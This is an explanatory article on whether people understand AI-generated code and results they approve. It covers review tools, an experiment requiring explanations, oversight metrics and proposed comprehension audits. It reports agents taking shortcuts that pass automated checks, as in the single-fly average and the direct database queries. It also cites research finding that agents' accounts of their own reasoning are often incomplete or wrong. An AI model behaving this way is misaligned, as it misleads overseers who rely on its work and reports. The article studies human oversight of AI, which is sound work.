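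Splitting an agent's work into smaller changes can make the reason for each one easier to see. If the agent had submitted "load eight files at once" and "batch each file separately" as two changes, the second would have needed its own justification. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) found even the usual saved versions of a codebase too coarse for the small, frequent and sometimes temporary changes they made with AI. But splitting up the work doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read, and it can hide problems that reviewers can see only by considering the changes together.

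### Drift across many changes

Reviewers normally see a diff, which compares old and new code. In *Beyond the 'Diff'*, Casserini, Facchini and Ferrario (2026) argue that each diff can look reasonable while the system gradually departs from its design, a process they call "agentic entropy".

In one example, all access to a web application's database has to go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by adding a cache, which stores recently used data for quick access. The agent fills the cache by querying the database directly. The catalogue gets faster, the tests pass, and the diff shows only a new import and a query. One such shortcut may do little harm, but after 20 of them, a security check added to the module would miss 20 routes to the data.

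Casserini and colleagues propose that people write the design rules in a form that software can read. Their tool would record the agent's reasoning and actions, display them as a graph and flag any step that conflicts with a rule. In their example, the agent writes in its reasoning that it will query the database directly for speed, so the tool flags that step. They haven't tested the tool on users and call for studies of whether it makes a reviewer's work easier.

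The tool depends partly on an agent's account of its own reasoning. Passi and Singh consider such accounts poor evidence because they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A team may not need them for the database rule, since an automatic check could reject any code that queries the database from outside the module. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees says that any rule that matters should be enforced automatically. The agent's account would be more useful for rules too vague to check automatically, but it is also harder to tell whether a step breaks those rules.

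*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that relies less on the agent's account. One AI model lists what a diff does without seeing the agent's summary. Another compares the list with what the developer seems to have wanted, then scores unfinished work and changes that nobody requested. For the data loader, the list might include "discards examples that don't fill a batch", which the supervisor never asked for. The tool would still have to treat this as important enough to mention, and its scores don't measure whether reviewers catch more faults when they use it.

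### Tracing a result back to the work

A result can be correct even if the method is wrong. In another of the biologists' tasks, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

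Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it. Clicking on the average speed, for example, would show that the data came from a single fly. Their fieldwork didn't test this feature. It would make checking much quicker, but the supervisor still has to decide to click, and may see no reason to when the answer looks right, as it did here. A team could deal with that by showing a few basic facts beside every result, such as how many flies it covers.

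### Making people explain the code

The clearest experimental evidence for slowing people down comes from a study of beginners. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) gave 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third worked by hand, and a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The rest used the same model but had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before they could add it.

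A second AI model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Participants needed a 3 to pass, which meant explaining why the code worked, not just restating what it did. Those who failed got guiding questions from the model and tried again.

Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and put a bug in everyone's application. The bug could make a course disappear from the user's list when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

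| Group | Average time to build | Average score of the application | Failed to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 min | 65% | 31% |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 min | 92% | 77% |
| AI with required explanations | 65 min | 89% | 39% |

Having to explain the code halved participants' failure rate. It added about 16 minutes, or a third, to their building time, but they still finished well before the participants working by hand. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 26 people, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from 14 to 63 percentage points.

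This requirement was also harder to click through than a permission prompt. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average, and 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code. At first, 72% of participants described the requirement as annoying or an obstacle. An engineer under pressure at work could get around it by asking another agent to write the explanation.

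The experiment may exaggerate how much explanations help in general. The software always asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the application keeps, and the planted fault was in that part of the program. Among the participants who had to explain their code and then repaired the fault, 64% said that having to explain it was the only reason they knew where to look. They might have done worse with a fault in a part the question didn't cover. Participants also made the repair right after building the application, so the experiment doesn't show how long their understanding lasts.

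Sankaranarayanan warns that the requirement might burden experts without helping them, because they already understand this kind of code. But an expert can be a beginner in a new codebase or technique, so the requirement might be worth using until they know the system. The six people who used AI freely and still repaired the fault asked for explanations voluntarily, about four times each on average, while those who failed hardly asked at all.

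### When there is too much to review

None of these measures gives reviewers more time. Stolze and Strässle propose "layered supervision", which divides the work among written guidance for agents, automatic checks and human review. They base this proposal on their five interviews and use a survey of 50 computer science alumni as background. In the survey, 24 people reported clear guidelines for using AI tools, and 23 reported only informal arrangements or no monitoring. Stolze and Strässle don't treat these results as representative, because the survey used a convenience sample.

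Teams can use reviewers' time better by scaling each review to the risk of the change. An interviewee said that a short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand its code line by line, whereas a database migration requires a precise understanding of every statement. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week to review 100 changes. Divided equally, that is 12 minutes per change. If the team spends 45 minutes on each of the 20 riskiest, the other 80 get less than four minutes each. This helps if the team can identify the risky changes, but any it misclassifies as safe will get less than a third of the review time they would have had under an equal split.

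A team could sort changes by what depends on them rather than by size, which is a poor guide to risk, and send anything that affects training data or the scoring of experiments to somebody who knows that data. The new data loader was an ordinary speed improvement, but all of the model's training data passed through it.

Teams can also reduce manual review by gradually automating it. When reviewers keep making the same comment, they can turn it into a check that runs on every change. Two of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees had added checks for duplicated code and breaches of the intended design. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a design is a good compromise, and would spend more of their time on such questions.

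Another interviewee suggested that people don't need to understand every line of code as long as good logs, diagrams and similar tools let them diagnose the system when they need to. Stolze and Strässle call this "operational explainability". The interviewee was Strässle, who later became a co-author of the paper, though Stolze checked his quotations independently. The study recorded what practitioners said and didn't test whether they could diagnose their systems.

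This is a reasonable standard for software that fails visibly, but people will diagnose a system only if they suspect something is wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one person running a platform written by AI. Trying out changes in a test environment worked well for behaviour that person could observe. The clearest failures were in less visible things, such as monitoring coverage and backups, which can be missing without causing trouble until somebody needs them.

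A team can also limit how much work enters the review queue. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees described a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for months without enough people to review them. The team eventually found design problems in a substantial feature and had to discard it and start again. He thought that without AI they would have produced less code and might have noticed the problems earlier.

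Suppose agents submit 30 changes a day and reviewers can check 20 properly. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one waits ten days for review. If the agents have to stop whenever 40 changes are waiting, a new one waits only two days. The team merges 20 changes a day either way, so the limit leaves agents idle at times but doesn't reduce output. A team could merge all 30 by checking them less carefully, and managers may well prefer that if they reward people for output. This is why Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

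### Which measures would expose the missing transcripts?

Requiring supervisors to explain a change before approving it is supported by the best experiment, but it would probably not have saved the tutoring transcripts. The supervisor could have explained correctly that the new code discards any examples that don't fill a batch, then approved it because this usually loses very little data. Preventing the loss would have required a question about the data, such as "Which files could this affect most?"

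An automatic test of the rule that every example must reach the model would have caught the fault before the merge. The existing test used one file that divided evenly into batches. A better one would use two files, with 96 and 32 examples, which together fill two batches of 64. The old code produces both batches because it carries the leftovers from the first file into the second. The new code produces one batch and discards half of the examples, so the test fails. An engineer who knows nothing about the transcripts could write this test, provided someone thinks to state the rule.

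A display of what happened to the data would have worked even without the rule. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which continuously showing the values inside a running program made AI-generated code less costly to check. For the data loader, the useful values are the numbers of examples from each source:

| Source | Examples in the files | Examples that reach the model | Lost |
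|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 large files | 10,000,000 | 9,984,000 | 0.16% |
| 400 tutoring files | 20,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 10,020,000 | 9,984,000 | 0.36% |

A supervisor who knew nothing about the loader would probably ask about the second row. If the display showed only the total, she would see a 0.36% loss and might reasonably ignore it.

A week later, the other agent reported that the transcripts made no difference. If its report had shown the same count of transcript examples used in training beside the result, the supervisor would have seen that it was zero and known that the comparison was worthless.

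## How can an organization test whether its people understand what they approve?

The simplest test is to ask people whether they understand, for example by adding a box to every pull request for the supervisor to tick if she understands the change. But people judge their own comprehension badly, according to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about AI in university mathematics. It cites studies in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with their measured understanding. Self-ratings are still somewhat informative, and the programmers in Oertel and colleagues' experiment who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. But a supervisor who had read every line of the new data loader could explain the code, so she would have ticked the box in good faith without knowing that some of the files were small.

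Many software companies don't measure review in other ways either. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their company doesn't measure how well review works, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. About 30% said their company tracks spending on AI tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, and fewer said it tracks defects that reach production.

### Indirect measures

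Chan and colleagues propose several metrics that could show how much oversight people at an AI company still exercise. One is how researchers spend their time, which software would track by classifying what is on their screens as, for example, writing code, designing experiments, directing an agent or reviewing its output. If a team's agents tripled their output while its members spent the same amount of time on review, the company would know that each piece of work was getting about a third as much review time, but not whether anyone had understood it. Chan and colleagues note that the software can't record mental effort or thinking away from the computer, and that staff may object to it on privacy grounds.

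Another metric covers high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run or deploy a model. Each time staff approved one, they would fill in a short survey on whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. They would also describe their oversight of the AI. If staff adopted nearly every recommendation unchanged, the company would have reason to look more closely, though the recommendations might simply be good. Staff may also understate the AI's role to protect their reputations.

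The oversight effectiveness retrospective is probably the most informative metric, and Chan and colleagues also expect it to take the most work. The company would draw a random sample of AI-generated pull requests, analyses and training-run logs. For each one, it would record whether and how a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, and what defects people had found, including how serious each was and when it was found. A rising defect rate would suggest that the oversight gap was growing.

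Comparing defect rates can be misleading if reviewers read risky changes more closely than routine ones. Suppose defects later turn up in 10% of the risky changes, which reviewers read closely, and 3% of the routine ones, which they only glanced at. Close reading would appear to more than triple the defect rate, even though the risky changes were more likely to have defects to begin with. To measure the effect of close reading, the company would have to compare changes of similar risk or choose at random which routine changes to read closely.

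Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, because they measure automation that has already happened. By the time the numbers look bad, a company may have little time to respond. Retrospectives are slowest to reveal the faults that matter most here, since a company can count a defect only after somebody has found it. If a company had held a retrospective the week after the data loader merged, it would have counted the change as sound. Time records and surveys are available sooner, but they still describe existing habits and past decisions.

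Bodkin and colleagues also object that nobody has said what value of these metrics would mean that automation has gone too far. They suggest further indicators, mostly from transcripts of people's sessions with agents: how specific the instructions are, how often people question the agent, how long they inspect its output, and whether the documentation matches the code. They would use these only to decide where to look more closely, because good scores don't prove that anyone understands the work.

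### A minimum level of understanding

A limit needs a definition of enough understanding. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system doing it. They divide this into three capacities:

- *verification*, which means finding contradictions and unsupported steps in an output instead of accepting it because it sounds right;
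- *reconstruction*, which means working out the assumptions, dependencies and trade-offs behind a result, under time pressure and without an AI summary;
- *boundary awareness*, which means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping to get help.

Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one capacity can't make up for a lack of another. For example, a supervisor reviewing the data loader could check that the new code was faster and explain exactly how it handled leftover examples. She would still fail on boundary awareness if she didn't notice that her approval depended on file sizes she had never looked at.

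People can understand what they approve without being able to do the job by hand. Developers have to know what must always remain true of their system, how it can fail and what its design is for, but they don't have to memorise a language's syntax. Lacking this understanding is also different from automation bias. A supervisor may distrust an agent, watch it carefully and notice that something is wrong, yet be unable to work out which assumption failed, and a warning to be more sceptical wouldn't help her.

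Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at the threshold instead of declining gradually, because the AI makes up for missing knowledge until something unusual happens. This is plausible for emergencies, in which a person either can or can't take over, but less so for ordinary fault-finding. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, the share of faults that people found fell in fairly even steps from handwritten code to AI-assisted code to unseen code, which suggests a gradual decline. If understanding declines gradually, any pass mark will be partly arbitrary, though a company may still need one.

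According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues propose periodic checks in which people must show their understanding without AI help, and the institution takes corrective action if they fall short. Bodkin and colleagues think this leaves open how an AI company would run such checks and what a failed check would stop.

### How a comprehension audit would work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues published a proposal for the comprehension audit, an oral examination that resembles a thesis defence or a design review. As of early December, no company appears to have reported a pilot.

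Each audit covers one *contribution*, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits (saved code changes) across many pull requests, or of hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

The auditors would ideally come from outside the company. They need expert technical knowledge of the field, and they start with the kind of training a new engineer gets. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled. They then study the code, the results and the records of past decisions without telling the team. If they find good evidence that people understood the work, or decide that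 it carries little risk, they can drop the audit and explain why in a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random.

The team learns of the audit only then. The meeting must happen soon enough that nobody can learn the work from scratch, and the contribution goes on hold if the team misses the deadline. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or answer questions. They must also say if an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood when they approved it.

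The required depth depends on the subject:

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and the reasons for decisions along the way | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and reasonable care |
| Why a model behaves as it does internally | No more than is usual in the industry |

At least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about each important point, but nobody has to know everything. If an expert leaves, the remaining contributors get time to relearn that part of the work, about two months for important systems according to Bodkin and colleagues.

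The auditors then give one of three grades. A *pass* may come with optional advice. A *conditional pass* means that the team must close a gap by a deadline, either because the gap is in something less critical or because a departing colleague left it. A single critical gap is enough for a *failure*. Contributors can ask for corrections to the draft report and appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team extra time to study.

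After a failure, work on the contribution stops, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. The pause lasts through any appeal and ends when the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases.

### What would pass and what would fail

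Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits, which they edited from drafts by an AI model. In one, a team has built a system that tries out different training settings, scores each run and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. The team's leader describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the system leaves it out of the ranking, but a colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one on tests it never completed. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

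In the other audit, an engineer saw a benchmark score swing by six points, repeated the test on a different machine with a new random seed, got a normal result and reported only that one. When questioned, the engineer lists three possible causes, admits to not knowing which was responsible, and can't justify excluding the first result. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened. Bodkin and colleagues don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension because they want people to have no reason to hide such problems.

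This distinction will be hard to apply consistently. When someone says "I can't justify it", the cause could be a lapse of judgement or a gap in knowledge, and two auditors might reasonably disagree about which. A pass also doesn't mean the work is right. If the data-loading supervisor had known about the 400 small files and decided that losing them didn't matter, she might well have passed, and the tutoring transcripts would still have been missing.

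If the supervisor hadn't known which files lose the most, she would probably fail the test only if an auditor thought to ask. To think of that question, the auditor needs some of the context the supervisor lacks, although days of preparation offer a better chance of finding it than a quick review between other tasks.

A supervisor needs more than understanding to intervene. Gaube and colleagues also list authority, willingness, awareness of the current situation and coordination with other overseers. An engineer might explain every weakness of a training run to an auditor and still lack permission to stop it.

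### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. If auditors choose at random, each audit has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong, so *n* audits all find nothing with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

audits, rounded up. For *f* = 25% and *p* = 99%, this gives 4.605 / 0.288, or just over 16, so they need 17. Bodkin and colleagues give the same number and consider it a modest budget for a quarter.

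The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 70% of them, the share they can detect falls from 25% to 17.5%, and they need 24 audits.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Audits for a 99% chance if auditors recognise 70% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 130 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 64 |
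| 25% | 9 | 17 | 24 |

A company is already in serious trouble if a quarter of its contributions would fail an audit. Random audits take much longer to detect the start of a decline. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two audits a week for a pilot, and at that pace 17 audits take about two months, but 90 take most of a year. They recommend relying more on warning signs when failures are rare.

A clean record is also only limited evidence of a low failure rate. If all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could still be about 16%, because at that rate 17 random audits would all pass one time in twenty. If auditors recognise only 70% of failures, the true rate could be about 23%. Even if auditors recognised every failure, the company would need 59 clean audits to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%.

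Auditors can also fail teams that do understand their work. If they fail 5% of such teams, 17 audits have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure even in a company where every team understands its work. One failure should therefore lead to closer scrutiny, as Bodkin and colleagues intend, rather than to a conclusion about the whole company.

The calculation also requires a random sample of the whole company's work. If auditors took all 17 contributions from two teams to save preparation time, they would learn a lot about those teams and little about the others. Audits on this scale would also rarely catch a particular fault. In a company that finishes 2,000 contributions a quarter, 17 audits cover fewer than one in a hundred, so they would almost certainly miss the data loader. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits mainly to detect a widespread loss of understanding.

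### Would people cram?

A team that hears of an audit might rush to study its work or have an agent prepare its answers. Auditors can limit this by giving short notice and asking unplanned follow-up questions, which rehearsed answers rarely cover. They would also look for records from the time of the approval. These safeguards seem reasonable but imperfect. An agent can brief an engineer thoroughly in an afternoon, and the engineer has little reason to admit it. If agents also write the decision records, those records may look excellent even if nobody has read them.

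An engineer can also fail the audit even though her approval was informed. She may have understood the work in July and forgotten much of it by September. If she still maintains the system, failing may be the right result, since she'll need the knowledge when something breaks.

Bodkin and colleagues expect people to study their work before approving it if an audit might follow, so the possibility of an audit could help even if none takes place. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues also want audits to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review. This should make people more honest, but it could also make them feel less accountable, and the finding depends on that feeling.

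The low chance of an audit could weaken the incentive further. With 17 audits for 2,000 contributions, a team that finishes 20 contributions in a quarter has about a 16% chance of at least one audit. That might still be enough, because a failed audit would delay the team's release, which most teams want to avoid.

### Cost, independence and competition

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two outside auditors full-time for three months. That comes to about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. This is little time for a leading AI company, which may have more trouble finding auditors who know as much as its own experts. The pilot wouldn't include binding pauses, so the estimate also leaves out release delays, which could be the largest burden.

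The pilot would test whether the method is practical and whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, but it might not show whether audits work. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work very well or the audits were unable to detect that they didn't. A company could partly check this by adding mock audits of engineers who had read only an agent's summary of somebody else's contribution. If those engineers passed, the audits would be too easy.

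Independence is harder to arrange. Managers who want to release on schedule may pressure internal auditors. External auditors may depend on the company for income or continued access, and they have few leading AI companies to work for. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor and another body certifies the auditors. Until a government requires such audits, the company can end them when they become inconvenient.

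Competition makes that more likely. A company that pauses a release because three engineers couldn't explain a component may fall behind a rival that doesn't check. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also have reasons to avoid losing control of their systems, and that the leading ones are already accepting more outside scrutiny. This is their weakest reply, because the proposal leaves the company's research and engineering leaders to enforce the pauses while auditors monitor compliance. The people under the most pressure to release would therefore decide whether to obey. Bodkin and colleagues accept that an external mandate on all competitors would be the strongest protection.

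### Who gets the blame?

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she couldn't understand or control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Lin and colleagues similarly object that keeping a person "in the loop" after she no longer understands the system protects the institution by giving it someone to blame.

The risk is greater with agents than with simpler tools. Relins and Birks note that when a narrow tool produces a single risk score, an organisation can state what the tool contributed and who is answerable for acting on the score. When an agent does most of a project, both are much less clear.

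Bodkin and colleagues reply that engineers are supposed to understand and control what they build, and that the audits don't require them to explain what nobody in the field can. Responsibility is shared by the team, and an executive has to make sure the team closes the gap after a failure. The company must not punish individuals for the result.

These rules would help, but staff may doubt the promise because managers would receive the reports and know who attended. An engineer also doesn't always control how much she has to understand. If her manager expects her to run sixteen agents, she might fail an audit that she would have passed with four. An auditor could allow for this by recording how much work each contributor was supervising. The remedy might then be to reduce the number of agents, since telling her to study harder would put the blame on her, as Elish feared.

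### What existing rules require

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A person could arguably satisfy this wording by clicking "approve" without reading anything. Bodkin and colleagues looked for a leading AI company with a published scheme that makes further development depend on evidence that people understand what they are building, and found none.

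Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring informed approval. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, although Bodkin and colleagues think the article poorly specifies how much those people must understand. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and policing, and an agent writing training code inside an AI company wouldn't normally qualify. The article also concerns the system's design, so a developer could comply by making a system understandable without anyone checking whether a particular supervisor had understood it.

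The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines reactor operators before it licenses them, and the Federal Aviation Administration sets comparable standards for pilots. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these examinations cover systems built on well-understood principles, unlike AI models. An operator's knowledge also stays useful for years because reactors change slowly, whereas AI agents can rewrite a data loader in an afternoon.

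A licence is also better evidence of a person's general competence than of her understanding of a particular case. Ankolekar (2026), writing about medical AI, cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists more likely to misread mammograms, regardless of their experience. Ankolekar uses this to question the legal assumption that human oversight guarantees meaningful review.

| Requirement or commitment | What it covers | Does it test a person's understanding? |
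|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system's design lets people understand and oversee it | No |
| US licensing of reactor operators | Whether a person is competent to operate a reactor | Yes, but not for each decision |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Whether a company has certain management processes | No |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments on evaluators | Access for independent evaluators | No |
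| Comprehension audits (proposed) | Whether a team understands a particular contribution | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover the development of their models. In September 2026, both committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic called for governments to make this compulsory. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work. The access would remove one practical obstacle to such testing, since an evaluator who can already read the code and decision records would mainly need the company's permission to question the people who approved them.
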